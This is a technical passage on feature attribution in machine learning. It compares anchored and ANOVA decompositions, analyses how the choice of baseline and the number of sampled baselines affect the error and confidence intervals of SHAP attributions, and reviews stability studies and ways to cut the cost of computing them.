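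Let X be a random input and Z a random baseline, drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding the anchored constant f(Z) and the d main effects f(X_j, Z_-j) − f(Z) gives the approximation

Σ f(X_j, Z_-j) − (d − 1)·f(Z), summed over all features j

This expression is linear in f, so we can apply it to each ANOVA component of f separately and add up the results. Take a component g_S of order l, where l is at least 2. It ignores the d − l features outside S, so for each of those features the first sum simply contains g_S(Z). These terms cancel d − l of the d − 1 copies that we subtract, which leaves l − 1 copies. The error for this component is therefore

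g_S(X) − Σ g_S(X_j, Z_-j) + (l − 1)·g_S(Z), summed over the l features j in S

Because the features are independent, X, Z and all the mixed inputs have the same distribution. Each value of g_S in the expression therefore has variance Var g_S.

The values are also uncorrelated. Any two of the inputs differ in at least one feature of S, where one input takes its value from X and the other from Z. Averaging the product of the two values of g_S over one of these draws gives zero, because an ANOVA component averages to zero over each of its own features.

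The variance of the error is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient. The first term contributes 1, the l mixed inputs contribute l, and the last term contributes (l − 1)², all in units of Var g_S:

1 + l + (l − 1)² = l² − l + 2

The errors for different components are uncorrelated for the same reason the components are, so we can add the errors over all components, which gives the theorem. Components of order 1 cause no error, because for them the expression reduces to g_S(X) − g_S(X) = 0.

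Rahman's proof is longer. It expands the squared error into the average of f², the average of the squared approximation, and a cross term. The averaging identity turns the anchored sum in the cross term into the ANOVA sum. For the squared approximation, Rahman uses a formula by Sobol′ for the average product of two outputs whose inputs share some features, and then counts how often each variance occurs.

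In the running example, we drop only the interaction. Its ANOVA variance is 1, so the theorem gives an expected anchored error of 1 × 4 = 4. We can confirm this directly, because the anchored interaction is (x1 − z1)·(x2 − z2) and each squared difference averages 2.

### When keeping more components makes things worse

The factor grows roughly as the square of the order, so a tiny high-order component can ruin the approximation. Rahman illustrates this with a function of 100 features, which he calls contrived. The main effects account for 99.9% of the variance, and the remaining 0.1% comes from the interaction of all 100 features. The ANOVA error is 0.001 times the variance. For a random baseline, the factor is 100² − 100 + 2 = 9,902, so the expected error is 9.902 times the variance. Always predicting the mean would give an error equal to the variance.

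Rahman shows that also keeping the interactions between pairs of features increases the anchored approximation's expected error in this example to about 24,498 times the variance. The ANOVA error stays at 0.001 because no pair of features has an ANOVA interaction. The anchored pair interactions are nonzero because the interaction of all 100 features contributes to them when the other 98 features are fixed at their baseline values.

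Rahman also derives the expected error when we keep components up to any order m. It is at least 2^(m+1) times the ANOVA error, so at least 8 times if we stop at pairs and 16 times if we stop at triples. The factor 2^(m+1) comes from ANOVA components of order m + 1. The anchored decomposition of such a component has a single component of order m + 1, and that is the only one we drop. By inclusion-exclusion, the dropped component is a sum of 2^(m+1) outputs of the ANOVA component, with alternating signs. These outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the expected error is 2^(m+1) times the variance of the ANOVA component. The factor is larger for ANOVA components of higher order.

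Rahman gets the exact factor for a component of order l by first finding the factor for a component that involves all d features and then replacing d with l. His argument for this replacement is rather loose, but the formula is correct. By minimality, the anchored decomposition of a component involves only the features the component uses, so we can treat the component as a function of l features.

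Rahman thinks realistic functions are unlikely to behave like the example with 100 features, because their high-order components usually shrink quickly or vanish. Suppose there are 20 features, and the variance of a component falls by a constant factor with each feature added to its subset. Rahman calculates that if this factor is more than about 21.5, the expected anchored error falls with every order we add. With a factor of 5, the error first rises and then falls. The factor has to be large partly because the number of subsets grows quickly with the order, from 20 main effects to 190 pairs.

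All these results are averages over random baselines, and they don't rule out a particular baseline that does much better. In the running example, the mean squared error after dropping the interaction is

(1 + (z1 − 1)²)·(1 + (z2 − 1)²)

This error is 4 when the baseline is any of the four possible inputs, 2 when it is (2, 1), and 1 when it is the mean input. The last value equals the ANOVA error, which is the lowest possible.

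### Product functions

For one class of functions, a single baseline can reproduce every ANOVA component at every input. Zhang, Choi and Karniadakis (2012), in *Error Estimates for the ANOVA Method with Polynomial Chaos Interpolation*, study functions that are products of one factor for each feature:

f(x) = f_1(x1)·f_2(x2)·…·f_d(xd)

Let τ_k be the average of the factor f_k. If the features are independent, the ANOVA component for a subset S is

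g_S(x) = [product of (f_k(x_k) − τ_k) over all k in S] · [product of τ_k over all k not in S]

The anchored component has the same form, with f_k(z_k) in place of τ_k. If we choose each z_k so that f_k(z_k) = τ_k, the two decompositions are identical. When a factor is continuous and its feature ranges over an interval, such a z_k always exists, since the average lies between the factor's smallest and largest values. Finding these values requires one average per feature, which is much easier than averaging over all features jointly.

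For f = x1·x2², with each feature again 0 or 2, the factors x1 and x2² average 1 and 2, so the right baseline is (1, √2). At (2, 2), this baseline gives 2 for each of the four components (the constant, the main effects of x1 and x2, and their interaction), matching the ANOVA decomposition. Using the mean input (1, 1) as the baseline gives 1, 1, 3 and 3. A baseline whose output equals the mean output isn't enough either, because every factor has to equal its own average.

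This also explains why the mean input works as a baseline for multilinear functions. Each term is a product of distinct features, and the average of the factor x_k is its value at the mean of feature k, so the same baseline works for every term. The running example has no common baseline, because the term x1·x2 requires z2 = 1 and the term x2² requires z2 = √2.

The best baseline also depends on how we measure the error. Besides the mean squared error, Zhang and colleagues consider the largest error at any input. Their bound on it uses a weight for each feature, which is the largest difference between f_k and f_k(z_k), divided by the absolute value of f_k(z_k). If no factor changes sign, the weights are smallest when each f_k(z_k) is halfway between the minimum and maximum of f_k. For the factor x2² on the interval from 0 to 2, the halfway value is 2 and the weight is 1. If x2 is uniform,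 the average of the factor is 4/3, and a baseline that matches it gives a weight of 2. The halfway rule minimizes the weights in the bound, but not necessarily the error.

Even the best baseline can't make a low-order anchored sum accurate if the important components have high order. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a product of ten cubes, x1³·x2³·…·x10³, with features uniform between 0 and 1. The function is very smooth, but its ANOVA components of orders up to six miss more than a quarter of its variance, and no anchored sum with the same orders can do better.

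### Comparing the strategies

Gao and Hesthaven know of no rigorous rule for choosing the best baseline for a general function, so they compared four strategies in experiments: a random point, the point whose output is closest to the mean, the halfway rule for product functions, and their own proposal, the center of a sparse grid. A sparse grid is a set of points for computing integrals over many variables. It leaves out most of the combinations a full grid would contain.

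The proposed center comes from the simplest integration rule for each feature, which uses a single point. For a uniform feature, this point is the middle of the range. For other distributions, it comes from a one-point Gaussian rule, which places it at the mean. The center is therefore just the mean input.

Gao and Hesthaven prove that when the baseline is the center of the grid, components above a certain order don't change the grid's estimate of the integral. At level 6, for example, every grid point differs from the center in at most five features. A component of order 6 or higher therefore always has at least one of its features at the baseline value, so it is zero at every grid point. The theorem establishes when to stop adding components but, as they note, not how accurate the result is.

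They tested the strategies on six standard functions of ten features, first with uniform features and then with features from a beta distribution, which gives some parts of the range more weight than others. In each test they summed the components up to a given order, integrated the sum, and compared the result with the integral of f. With uniform features, the relative error reached about one in a million for most of the functions, except one with kinks, which was harder for every strategy. The center did best on all six functions, and the tests with beta-distributed features led to the same conclusion.

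The test somewhat favours the center as the baseline. With that baseline, the sum of all components up to order 5 equals f at every point of the level-6 grid, so the test only compares that grid with the finer grid used for the reference value. With another baseline, the sum can differ from f at those points, so its error also includes the missing components above order 5.

In their last experiment, the function is the kinetic energy, at a fixed time, of a particle moving under the gravity of 25 fixed bodies whose masses are uncertain. With all components up to order 2, the anchored sum was as accurate as the ANOVA sum and took less than a hundredth of the computation. This result tempers Rahman's conclusion that anchored approximations should be used with caution, since his factors are for random baselines and this baseline was not random. But the case was easy, because Gao and Hesthaven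 represented the energy by a second-order polynomial in the masses, which has no interactions among three or more features.

### A good approximation can have the wrong components

An attribution has a different aim from these approximations. A person who reads that feature 2 contributed 4 wants that number to be right, and doesn't necessarily care whether a few components could replace the model. A baseline can give the best possible approximation without an interaction and still give different attributions from the ANOVA decomposition. The mean input does this in the running example, where its constant and main effects add up to the same total as the ANOVA ones for every x. At (2, 2) that total is 7, but the mean input gives a constant of 2 and main effects of 1 and 4, while the ANOVA decomposition gives a constant of 3 and main effects of 1 and 3.

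Gao and Hesthaven's tests on the six functions have the same limitation. They compare integrals, so they measure how well the components recover the average output, where errors in individual components can cancel.

The theorems of Wang and Rahman apply when someone reports only main effects and treats their sum as a simplified model. With a randomly chosen baseline, that model can be much less accurate than the sum of the ANOVA main effects, even when the interactions are small. The factors in the theorems don't measure errors in Shapley attributions, which use the components of every order.

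A quick check before using the mean input as the baseline is to compare the model's output there with its average output over a sample of baselines. In the running example these are 2 and about 3, so at least the constant is wrong. Even if the two numbers agree, the other components may still be wrong, as they are for the baseline (2, 1).

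## The sampling error from a finite number of baselines

A single baseline rarely reproduces the averaged components, and averaging over every possible baseline is usually too slow, so in practice we average over a sample. We draw n baselines Z^(1), …, Z^(n) independently from the baseline distribution, compute the anchored component for each, and take the mean:

ĝ_S(x) = [g_S(x; Z^(1)) + … + g_S(x; Z^(n))] / n

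By the averaging identity, each term has expectation g_S(x), the marginal component, so their mean is an unbiased estimator of g_S(x) for every n. Because the baselines are independent, the estimator's variance is V/n, where V is the variance of g_S(x; Z) for one random baseline Z. The standard error is √(V/n), so halving it takes four times as many baselines. This holds even if the features depend on one another, as long as V is finite.

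The estimated components also add up to exactly f(x) for every n, because the anchored components do for each baseline. This requires the same baselines for every subset. In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x2² at (2, 2), taking the constant from the baseline (0, 2) and the other components from (2, 0) would give 4 + 0 + 8 + 0 = 12 instead of 8. With shared baselines the total is right even if n = 1, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual components are accurate.

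### The variance for independent features

If the features are independent, we can compute V from the ANOVA decomposition of f, where f_U is the component for a subset U. The anchored component for S is linear in f, so it is the sum of the anchored components for S of each f_U. By minimality, f_U contributes to this sum only if U contains every feature of S.

For each of these, inclusion-exclusion gives a sum of 2^|S| terms with alternating signs. Each feature in S comes from x in half of the terms and from the baseline in the other half. The features of U outside S always come from the baseline. Let T be the set of features that come from the baseline in a given term. Then U = S ∪ T, and every subset T of D occurs exactly once:

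g_S(x; Z) = Σ ± f_(S∪T)(x_(S without T), Z_T), summed over all T ⊆ D

The term for the empty T is f_S(x), the component we want to estimate. Every other term is noise. It averages to zero over each feature in its T, because ANOVA components average to zero over each of their own features. Two terms with different sets T are uncorrelated for the same reason, since at least one feature belongs to only one of the sets. The variance is therefore the sum of the mean squares:

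V(x) = Σ E[f_(S∪T)(x_(S without T), Z_T)²], summed over all nonempty T

For the main effect of feature 2 in the running example, T = {1} contributes 1, T = {2} contributes 9 and T = {1, 2} contributes 1, so V = 11. This matches the variance computed directly from the four anchored main effects, 4, 0, 8 and 0.

V depends on the input. If x1 were 4 instead of 2, V for the main effect of feature 1 would rise from 3 to 11, because the interaction (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1) varies more with x2 when x1 is far from its mean. Unusual inputs, which people often want explained, can therefore need more baselines than typical ones.

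If we also average over x, each expectation becomes the variance of f_(S∪T). For a given superset U of S there are 2^|S| sets T with S ∪ T = U, except that for U = S we have to leave out the empty set. So

average of V(x) = 2^|S| · (superset variance of S) − Var f_S(X)

The first term comes from a known identity. Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating Mean Dimensionality of Analysis of Variance Decompositions*, expressed the superset variance as a mean square. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

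superset variance of S = E[g_S(X; Z)²] / 2^|S|

where X and Z are independent random inputs. The formula for the average of V follows from this in one step, because a variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and the mean here is f_S(x).

| Component | Value at (2, 2) | Superset variance | ANOVA variance | V | Standard error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0.33 |
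| Feature 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Feature 2 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.33 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 |

In this example V is the same at all four inputs, because each ANOVA component has the same absolute value everywhere. The formula requires the features to be independent. If x1 always equals x2, the only baselines are (0, 0) and (2, 2), and V is 16 for the constant, 0 for feature 1, and 4 each for feature 2 and the interaction.

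The identity also lets us estimate the superset variance, which, as Owen recounts, Hooker used in 2004 to measure the effect of dropping every interaction that contains S. We draw many random pairs of an input and a baseline, square the anchored component for each pair, average the squares, and divide by 2^|S|. One baseline per input is enough. If the superset variance is zero, every sample gives exactly zero, because squares can have an expectation of zero only if they are all zero. Zeros for many random pairs are therefore good evidence that the model has no interaction containing S, while a zero at one input is only weak evidence.

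### Why high-order interactions need many more baselines

If no larger interaction contains S, V is on average 2^|S| − 1 times the variance of the component itself. To get a standard error one tenth of the component's typical size, we then need 100 baselines for a main effect, 300 for a pair, 700 for a triple and 102,300 for an interaction of ten features. We need more if larger interactions contain S.

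This is because an anchored interaction is a signed sum of 2^|S| outputs. The random parts of those outputs are uncorrelated on average, so their variances add, while most of what the outputs have in common cancels.

An extreme case is the product of ten features, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, at the input where all ten are 1. The anchored interaction of all ten features is the product of the differences 1 − z_j. This is 1,024 if every baseline value is −1, and 0 for the other 1,023 possible baselines. The average over all baselines is 1, the correct value, and V is 1,023. With 100 random baselines, there is a 91% chance that the estimate is 0, and otherwise it is at least 10.24.

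### Additive approximations

The same reasoning applies to the sum of the constant and the main effects, used as an approximation to f. If we average this sum over n baselines, its expected value is the ANOVA sum. Its expected squared error is therefore the ANOVA error, which does not depend on n, plus a sampling variance that shrinks as 1/n. With n = 1, this is the error in Wang's theorem for one random baseline.

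In the running example, the ANOVA error is 1 and the error for one random baseline is 4. The sampling variance of the sum is therefore 3, and the error for n baselines is

1 + 3/n

With n baselines, an ANOVA component of order l ≥ 2 contributes its variance times 1 + (l² − l + 1)/n. For a second-order component, this factor is 2 with three baselines and 1.03 with a hundred.

Averaging helps most where a single random baseline gives the largest error. In Rahman's example with 100 features, where 0.1% of the variance comes from the interaction of all 100, averaging over n baselines gives an error of 0.001 + 9.901/n as a share of the variance. It takes ten baselines to do better than always predicting the mean. With 100 baselines the error is about 0.1, which is tolerable for many purposes but still about a hundred times the ANOVA error.

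### Shapley attributions

At (2, 2), the Shapley attributions for the four baselines are (2, 6), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (0, 0). They average 1.5 for feature 1 and 3.5 for feature 2, with variances of 2.75 and 12.75. With 100 baselines, the standard errors of the average attributions are 0.17 and 0.36.

Shapley attributions don't have the problem with high-order interactions. For one baseline and one order of restoring the features, the attribution of feature j is the difference between two outputs whose inputs differ only in feature j. When the features are independent, Liu and Owen's identity for a single feature implies that the mean square of this difference over random inputs and baselines is twice the superset variance of j. Averaging over restoration orders can't increase the mean square, so the variance of a Shapley attribution, averaged over inputs, is at most twice the superset variance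 of its feature, however high the order of the interactions.

In the product of ten features, each Shapley attribution is 0.1, and its standard error with 100 baselines is about 0.02. These attributions are equal shares of a ten-way interaction whose value is 1, and the standard error of that interaction with the same baselines is 3.2. A sample that is nearly useless for estimating an interaction can therefore still give good estimates of its shares.

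### Confidence intervals

Nobody knows V for a real model, but the sample gives an estimate of it. Merrick and Taly compute the Shapley attribution separately for each baseline and take the standard deviation s of these n numbers. A 95% confidence interval for the average attribution is then

mean ± 1.96 · s/√n

The same formula works for a component, and it needs no further model outputs if the software keeps a separate result for each baseline instead of averaging the outputs first. If the software also samples subsets of features, the interval covers the errors from sampling both baselines and subsets, as long as each baseline has its own independent sample of subsets.

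For the model of bicycle rentals, 100 random baselines gave the hour of the day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. The interval for whether it was a working day ran from −1 to 12. So 100 baselines weren't enough to establish the sign of either attribution. With the full test set as baselines, the intervals shrank, running from 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and from 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day.

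The first interval for the hour implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals between baselines. The hour's effects are large and have opposite signs, so their average of 3 is hard to estimate and a poor summary of the hour's importance. An interval of plus or minus one rental would take about 65,000 baselines.

### When the intervals mislead

The interval is calculated from the variation within the sample, so it fails if the sample misses the baselines with the largest effects. In the income model, Merrick and Taly found that the attribution to capital gains averaged −0.70 relative to a group containing 4.4% of the baselines. It was close to zero relative to the rest, so this group accounts for nearly all of the overall average of −0.03. A random sample of 20 baselines has a 41% chance of missing the group entirely, compared with about 1% for a sample of 100. When the sample misses the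 group, the estimate and the standard deviation are both close to zero, which produces a narrow interval around the wrong number.

The running example has a milder version of this problem. The anchored interaction is 4 for the baseline (0, 0) and 0 for the other three. Ten baselines have a 5.6% chance of not including (0, 0), and the interval then runs from 0 to 0 although the correct value is 1. In the product of ten features, this happens 91% of the time with 100 baselines.

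Small samples cause another error even when no baseline is unusual, because the multiplier 1.96 assumes that s is accurate. With five baselines and normally distributed attributions, the correct multiplier is 2.78, and it can be larger if the attributions are skewed.

To judge whether one feature matters more than another, it is better to subtract their attributions for each baseline and compute an interval for the mean difference, because separate intervals don't measure that difference directly. In the running example, feature 2's attribution minus feature 1's is 4, −4, 8 and 0 for the four baselines, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 20. Adding the two attributions' variances would give only 15.5, because a baseline that raises one attribution tends to lower the other. With ten baselines, feature 1 wrongly ranks first in 6% of samples and ties with feature 2 in another 4%.

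If we compute 95% intervals for twenty features, we should expect one to be wrong by chance. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for lenders, who have to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Its method divides the permitted probability of error by the number of features, which widens every interval. It then keeps sampling until the intervals of the top k features overlap those of the rest by no more than a small tolerance. This avoids wasting samples on features that are clearly in or out of the top k.

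Their samples are subsets of features, with one default baseline, but the stopping rule would work equally well for averages over baselines. However, repeated checking gives more chances to stop on a lucky sample, and dividing by the number of features does not appear to correct for this.

A test can also leave features unranked when the evidence is too weak. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) reports that, in experiments with neural networks, a test at the 5% level failed to confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

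### Error relative to the dataset and to the population

The sampling error in the average over baselines depends on what the baseline distribution represents. A bank may want to compare an applicant with the 1,000 people who applied last year, or with applicants in general. Using all 1,000 rows as baselines gives the exact answer for the first comparison, but leaves some error in the second because those rows are only a sample of applicants in general.

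If we draw n of N rows without replacement, the variance splits into two parts:

V/n = V·(1/n − 1/N) + V/N

The first part is the error relative to the dataset, and the second is the dataset's error relative to the population. For feature 2 in the running example, with 100 rows drawn from 1,000, the standard error is 0.31 relative to the dataset and 0.33 relative to the population. If we use all 1,000 rows, the standard error relative to the dataset falls to zero, but the standard error relative to the population only falls to 0.10, and no method of computation can reduce it further without more data.

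The interval from 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour of the day reflects uncertainty about the population behind the test set, because Merrick and Taly used every row of the test set. Someone who only wants a comparison with those rows doesn't need an interval.

If the n sampled rows are treated as the whole baseline distribution, the computed components are exact by definition. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when it describes the background data as part of what an attribution measures. This is formally right, but few people want to know how an applicant compares with one particular random sample of 100 rows. If another sample would have served equally well, the difference between the two explanations is sampling error.

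### Measurements of stability

In an early measurement of this error, *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care. They used DeepSHAP, the fast approximation for neural networks, to explain its predictions for 13,476 hospital admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random sets of baselines and recomputed the explanations with each set.

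The variance of the attributions fell roughly as the formula predicts. If we add up their figures for all 21 variables, the total falls from 1,657 with 100 rows to 256 with 500 and 130 with 1,000. Going from 500 rows to 1,000 almost exactly halves the total, as expected. Going from 100 to 500 divides it by 6.5 instead of 5, which is not surprising because each variance is an estimate from 100 simulations. They also used the absolute values of the attributions, so the formula for V need not apply exactly.

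The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all patients, then split each ranking into quarters and compared these between runs. One score measures how far two runs put the same variables in a quarter, regardless of order. It averaged 0.87 with 100 rows and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 means perfect agreement. A stricter score, which measures how far variables have the same neighbours in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Both scores were higher for the top and bottom quarters than for the middle ones, so the most and least important variables were easier to identify than the rest.

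Ranking features by absolute values has a further problem when the sample of baselines is small, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. A feature whose true attribution is zero for every patient gets a positive importance, about 0.8 times the standard error if the errors are normally distributed. A feature with noisy attributions can therefore rank above one with a small but steady effect. Using more baselines reduces this bias, but adding patients does not.

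The study by Yuan and colleagues covers one dataset and one kind of network. Hwang and colleagues tested five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, drawing 100 background rows at random five times. Rankings changed most for a transformer network trained on part of a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. Between pairs of runs explaining the same prediction of the same model, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

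The attributions themselves barely changed. On the borrower data, the Euclidean distance between the attributions from 100 random rows and those from the full training data averaged between 0.006 and 0.010, for models whose output is a probability. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had attributions of similar size, so small errors were enough to reorder them. This also fits their finding that confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. An applicant who is told only the main reason for a refusal could easily get a different reason from a second run, even though the attributions would differ little.

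Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not fully separate the effect of the baselines from the effect of sampling feature subsets. This is probably a minor concern for the borrower data, because ten features have 1,024 possible subsets and their budget of 1,024 is enough to cover them all.

They also varied the random seed used to train the model. On the small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing new baselines did, while on the large ones the baselines mattered more. So with a few hundred training rows, even a precise average over baselines may describe a model that would have been different if trained with another seed.

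*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) reports results that look more reassuring. For a random forest predicting Californian house prices, ten random backgrounds gave attributions very similar to those from all 16,512 training rows. This doesn't conflict with the results for borrowers, because the comparison was of the attributions and not the rankings.

More computation elsewhere does not make up for too few baselines. *RankingSHAP* (2024) repeatedly explains a model that ranks search results. Sampling more feature subsets kept making the runs more alike when they all used the same background set, but the improvement levelled off when each run drew its own. Increasing the background set from 5 to 20 to 100 rows had no visible effect on stability in these experiments. The formula predicts an improvement if each run draws its own rows, so either the runs in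 that comparison shared their rows or another source of error was larger.

### The default of 100 rows

According to Yuan and colleagues, the documentation of the SHAP package suggested 100 random training rows as an adequate background. Merrick and Taly note that the package's KernelSHAP program displayed a warning if the user supplied more. Such a limit saves computation, since each extra row requires more model outputs, but the formula for the error gives no reason to choose 100 in particular.

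How many baselines we need depends on V and on the accuracy we want. For a 95% interval of plus or minus h, the number is

n = V · (1.96/h)²

In the running example, an interval of ±0.5 for the main effect of feature 2 requires 169 baselines, and an interval of ±0.1 requires 4,226. The same intervals for feature 1 require 46 and 1,152. A hundred baselines can therefore be more than enough for one feature but too few for another in the same explanation.

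Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many rows as computing time allows, perhaps the entire training set. They suggest a pilot run with 100 rows to see how long the computation takes. The same run also gives an estimate of V for every feature. If the resulting intervals are narrow and the top features are far apart, there is little reason to use more rows, although a pilot run, like any sample, can miss rare baselines.

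### Baselines that are not a random sample

These formulas all assume random draws. Geada and colleagues observe that SHAP tutorials often use the first 100 training rows, which they consider no more arbitrary than 100 random ones. That is fair if the file is shuffled, but many files are sorted by date, location or outcome, so the first 100 rows may all be of one kind.

Suppose we have 1,000 rows from the running example in a file sorted by prediction, lowest first, and we use the first 100 as baselines. About half the rows have a prediction of 0, so these baselines are all (0, 0) or (2, 0). The main effect of feature 2 is 4 for one of these and 8 for the other, so the average is about 6 instead of 3. The 95% interval runs from about 5.6 to 6.4. Using the first 400 rows narrows it to between 5.8 and 6.2, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

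Repeating the run doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the first 100 rows are the same every time. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that using cluster centres instead of random rows gave stable attributions that were often further from the full-data ones. A more useful check is to compare the average prediction over the chosen baselines with the average over the whole dataset. In the sorted file, these averages are 0 and about 3.

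## The cost in model evaluations and ways to reduce it

The number of baselines we can use depends on how many times we have to run the model for each one. With one baseline, an anchored component of order k takes 2^k model evaluations, one for each subset of its k features. A main effect takes 2, the interaction of a pair takes 4, and an interaction of ten features takes 1,024.

Computing every component for one baseline takes 2^d evaluations. One of the mixed inputs is x itself, which is the same for every baseline and needs only one evaluation, so n baselines take n(2^d − 1) + 1 evaluations. With 20 features and 100 baselines, that is 104,857,501 evaluations, which would take about 29 hours at one millisecond each.

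Most of those outputs are only needed for high-order components. By the explicit formula of Kuo and colleagues, components of order q or less use only the mixed inputs that take at most q features from x. The number of these per baseline is

C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, q)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the d features. With 30 features and orders up to 2, this is 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 evaluations per baseline. A hundred baselines take 46,600, or 47 seconds. The resulting components are exact for those baselines, but we learn nothing about the higher orders.

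Computing the components from the model outputs needs no further evaluations. For each feature in turn, we take the value for every subset that contains it and subtract the value for the same subset without it. With 20 features this is about 10.5 million subtractions per baseline, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

The formulas can overstate the cost when features have few possible values. For the running example, f = x1·x2 + x2² at (2, 2) with four baselines, they give 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 evaluations, but all 13 inputs come from the same set of four. Similarly, 13 yes-or-no features have only 8,192 combinations. If we store the model's output for each combination in a table, we can use it to compute the marginal components of every prediction, with any number of baselines.

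### Sampling orders together with baselines

Shapley attributions depend on components of every order, but we can estimate the attributions by sampling. We draw a baseline, change its features to their values in x one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes each time. Each pass gives an estimate for every feature and uses d + 1 outputs. One of these is f(x), which all passes share, so n baselines with one pass each take n·d + 1 evaluations. With 20 features and 100 baselines, that is 2,001 evaluations.

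We could also draw several orders for each baseline. With n baselines and m orders for each, the variance of a feature's estimated attribution is

A/n + B/(nm)

Here A is the variance of the exact single-baseline attribution across baselines, and B is the variance across orders for a fixed baseline, averaged over baselines. If we use N orders in total, nm = N, so the second term is B/N however we divide the orders among baselines. The first term is smallest when n = N, so for a fixed number of orders it is best to draw a new baseline for each one, which gives a variance of (A + B)/N.

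For feature 2 in the running example, the variance between baselines, A, is 12.75. With the baseline (0, 0), restoring feature 2 adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second. The order makes no difference with the other three baselines, so the average variance between orders, B, is 1. The standard error is 0.37 with a hundred baselines and one random order each, and 1.13 with ten baselines and ten random orders each.

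Using a baseline for a second order saves one evaluation, because f(z) is already known. For the same total number of evaluations, a second order is worthwhile only if B is more than 2(d − 1) times A. With 20 features, B would have to be more than 38 times A.

KernelSHAP samples subsets of features, estimates F_S for each subset by averaging over the background rows, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the attributions. Geada and colleagues point out that it has to run the model on every combination of a sampled subset and a background row. With 1,000 subsets and 100 rows, that is 100,000 evaluations. For a model with 20 features, the same number would be enough for 5,000 baselines with one feature order each.

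Crossing subsets with rows also limits how much the errors can average out. If we used the same m orders for all n baselines, the variance would be

A/n + C/m + (B − C)/(nm)

where C is the variance between orders that remains after averaging over all baselines. More baselines do not reduce C/m, and more orders do not reduce A/n. KernelSHAP's regression is not a plain average, so its variance isn't given exactly by this formula, but it has the same two limits. If KernelSHAP uses every subset, only the error from the baselines remains.

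### Fewer but better baselines

Random samples are often unbalanced. Suppose a dataset for the running example has 1,000 rows, 250 of each of the four kinds. Four rows, one of each kind, give the main effect of feature 2 exactly. But four random rows include all four kinds only about 9% of the time, and the estimate from them has a standard error of 1.66.

Thinning algorithms try to pick a small set of rows that represents the whole dataset. They compare rows with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two rows are. One such algorithm, kernel halving, goes through the rows in pairs and keeps one from each pair, favouring the one that leads to the smaller approximation error. The halving is repeated to reduce the dataset to a small set.

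These algorithms reduce an error called the maximum mean discrepancy. Each kernel defines a space of functions, in which smoother functions generally have a smaller norm. The discrepancy is the largest difference between a function's average over the chosen rows and its average over the dataset, among functions in this space with a norm of at most 1. Since F_S(x) is an average of f(x_S, z_-S) over baselines z, its error is at most the discrepancy times the norm of f(x_S, z_-S) as a function of z. For a model with jumps, such as a decision tree, this norm can be so large that the bound is useless.

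*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) proposes thinning the data before computing an explanation, which it calls "compress then explain". The paper states a bound that depends only on the discrepancy and the largest absolute value of f. This bound cannot hold for averages over the chosen rows themselves, because a model could return 1 at every chosen row and −1 at all the others, however well the chosen rows represent the data.

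Their experiments are better evidence for thinning than the bound is. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, with validation sets of 1,235 to 20,442 rows, and reduced each validation set to roughly the square root of its size, either by thinning or by random sampling. They compared the resulting explanations with those from the full set, and repeated this 33 times. Thinned baselines gave a mean absolute error 20% to 45% lower than random ones, and the error varied about half as much between repetitions. For KernelSHAP on a dataset of home-equity loans, the error fell by 39%.

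Random sampling error is proportional to 1/√n for n baselines, so matching an error 20% to 45% lower would take 1.6 to 3.3 times as many random baselines. This agrees with the two- to threefold saving that Baniecki and colleagues report from their other experiments, which also included boosted trees. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Cluster centres often gave larger errors than thinning, which is consistent with what Hwang and colleagues found.

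Newer theory suggests that the advantage can grow with the number of baselines. In *Low-Rank Thinning*, Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove that for some kernels the discrepancy shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, compared with 1/√n for random rows. Going from 100 baselines to 400 then cuts the bound to about a third, while random sampling halves the error. These kernels include polynomial kernels, so the result covers models that are low-degree polynomials, like the running example. For the Gaussian kernel that Baniecki and colleagues used, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows, unless the data lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

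Thinning reduces only the error relative to the dataset. It does not reduce the dataset's own error relative to the population, or the error from sampling orders or subsets. Because thinned rows are not independent draws, the usual formula s/√n does not give the standard error of their mean.

### Models with only low-order interactions

If we know something about the model's structure, we can eliminate the variance between orders. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (Hu and Wang, 2023) considers models whose interactions involve at most K features. If K is 2, we can take any order and its reverse, and average the two changes for each feature. Reversing the order swaps which of two interacting features comes first, so each receives their whole interaction in one order and none of it in the other, which averages to the half that the Shapley attribution requires.

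An order and its reverse take 2d − 1 evaluations per baseline, plus one for f(x). For 30 features and 100 baselines that is 5,901 evaluations, and the attributions are exact for those baselines. If we only want the average over baselines, though, using both orders saves evaluations only when B is about as large as A or larger, because it takes almost twice as many evaluations per baseline as a single order.

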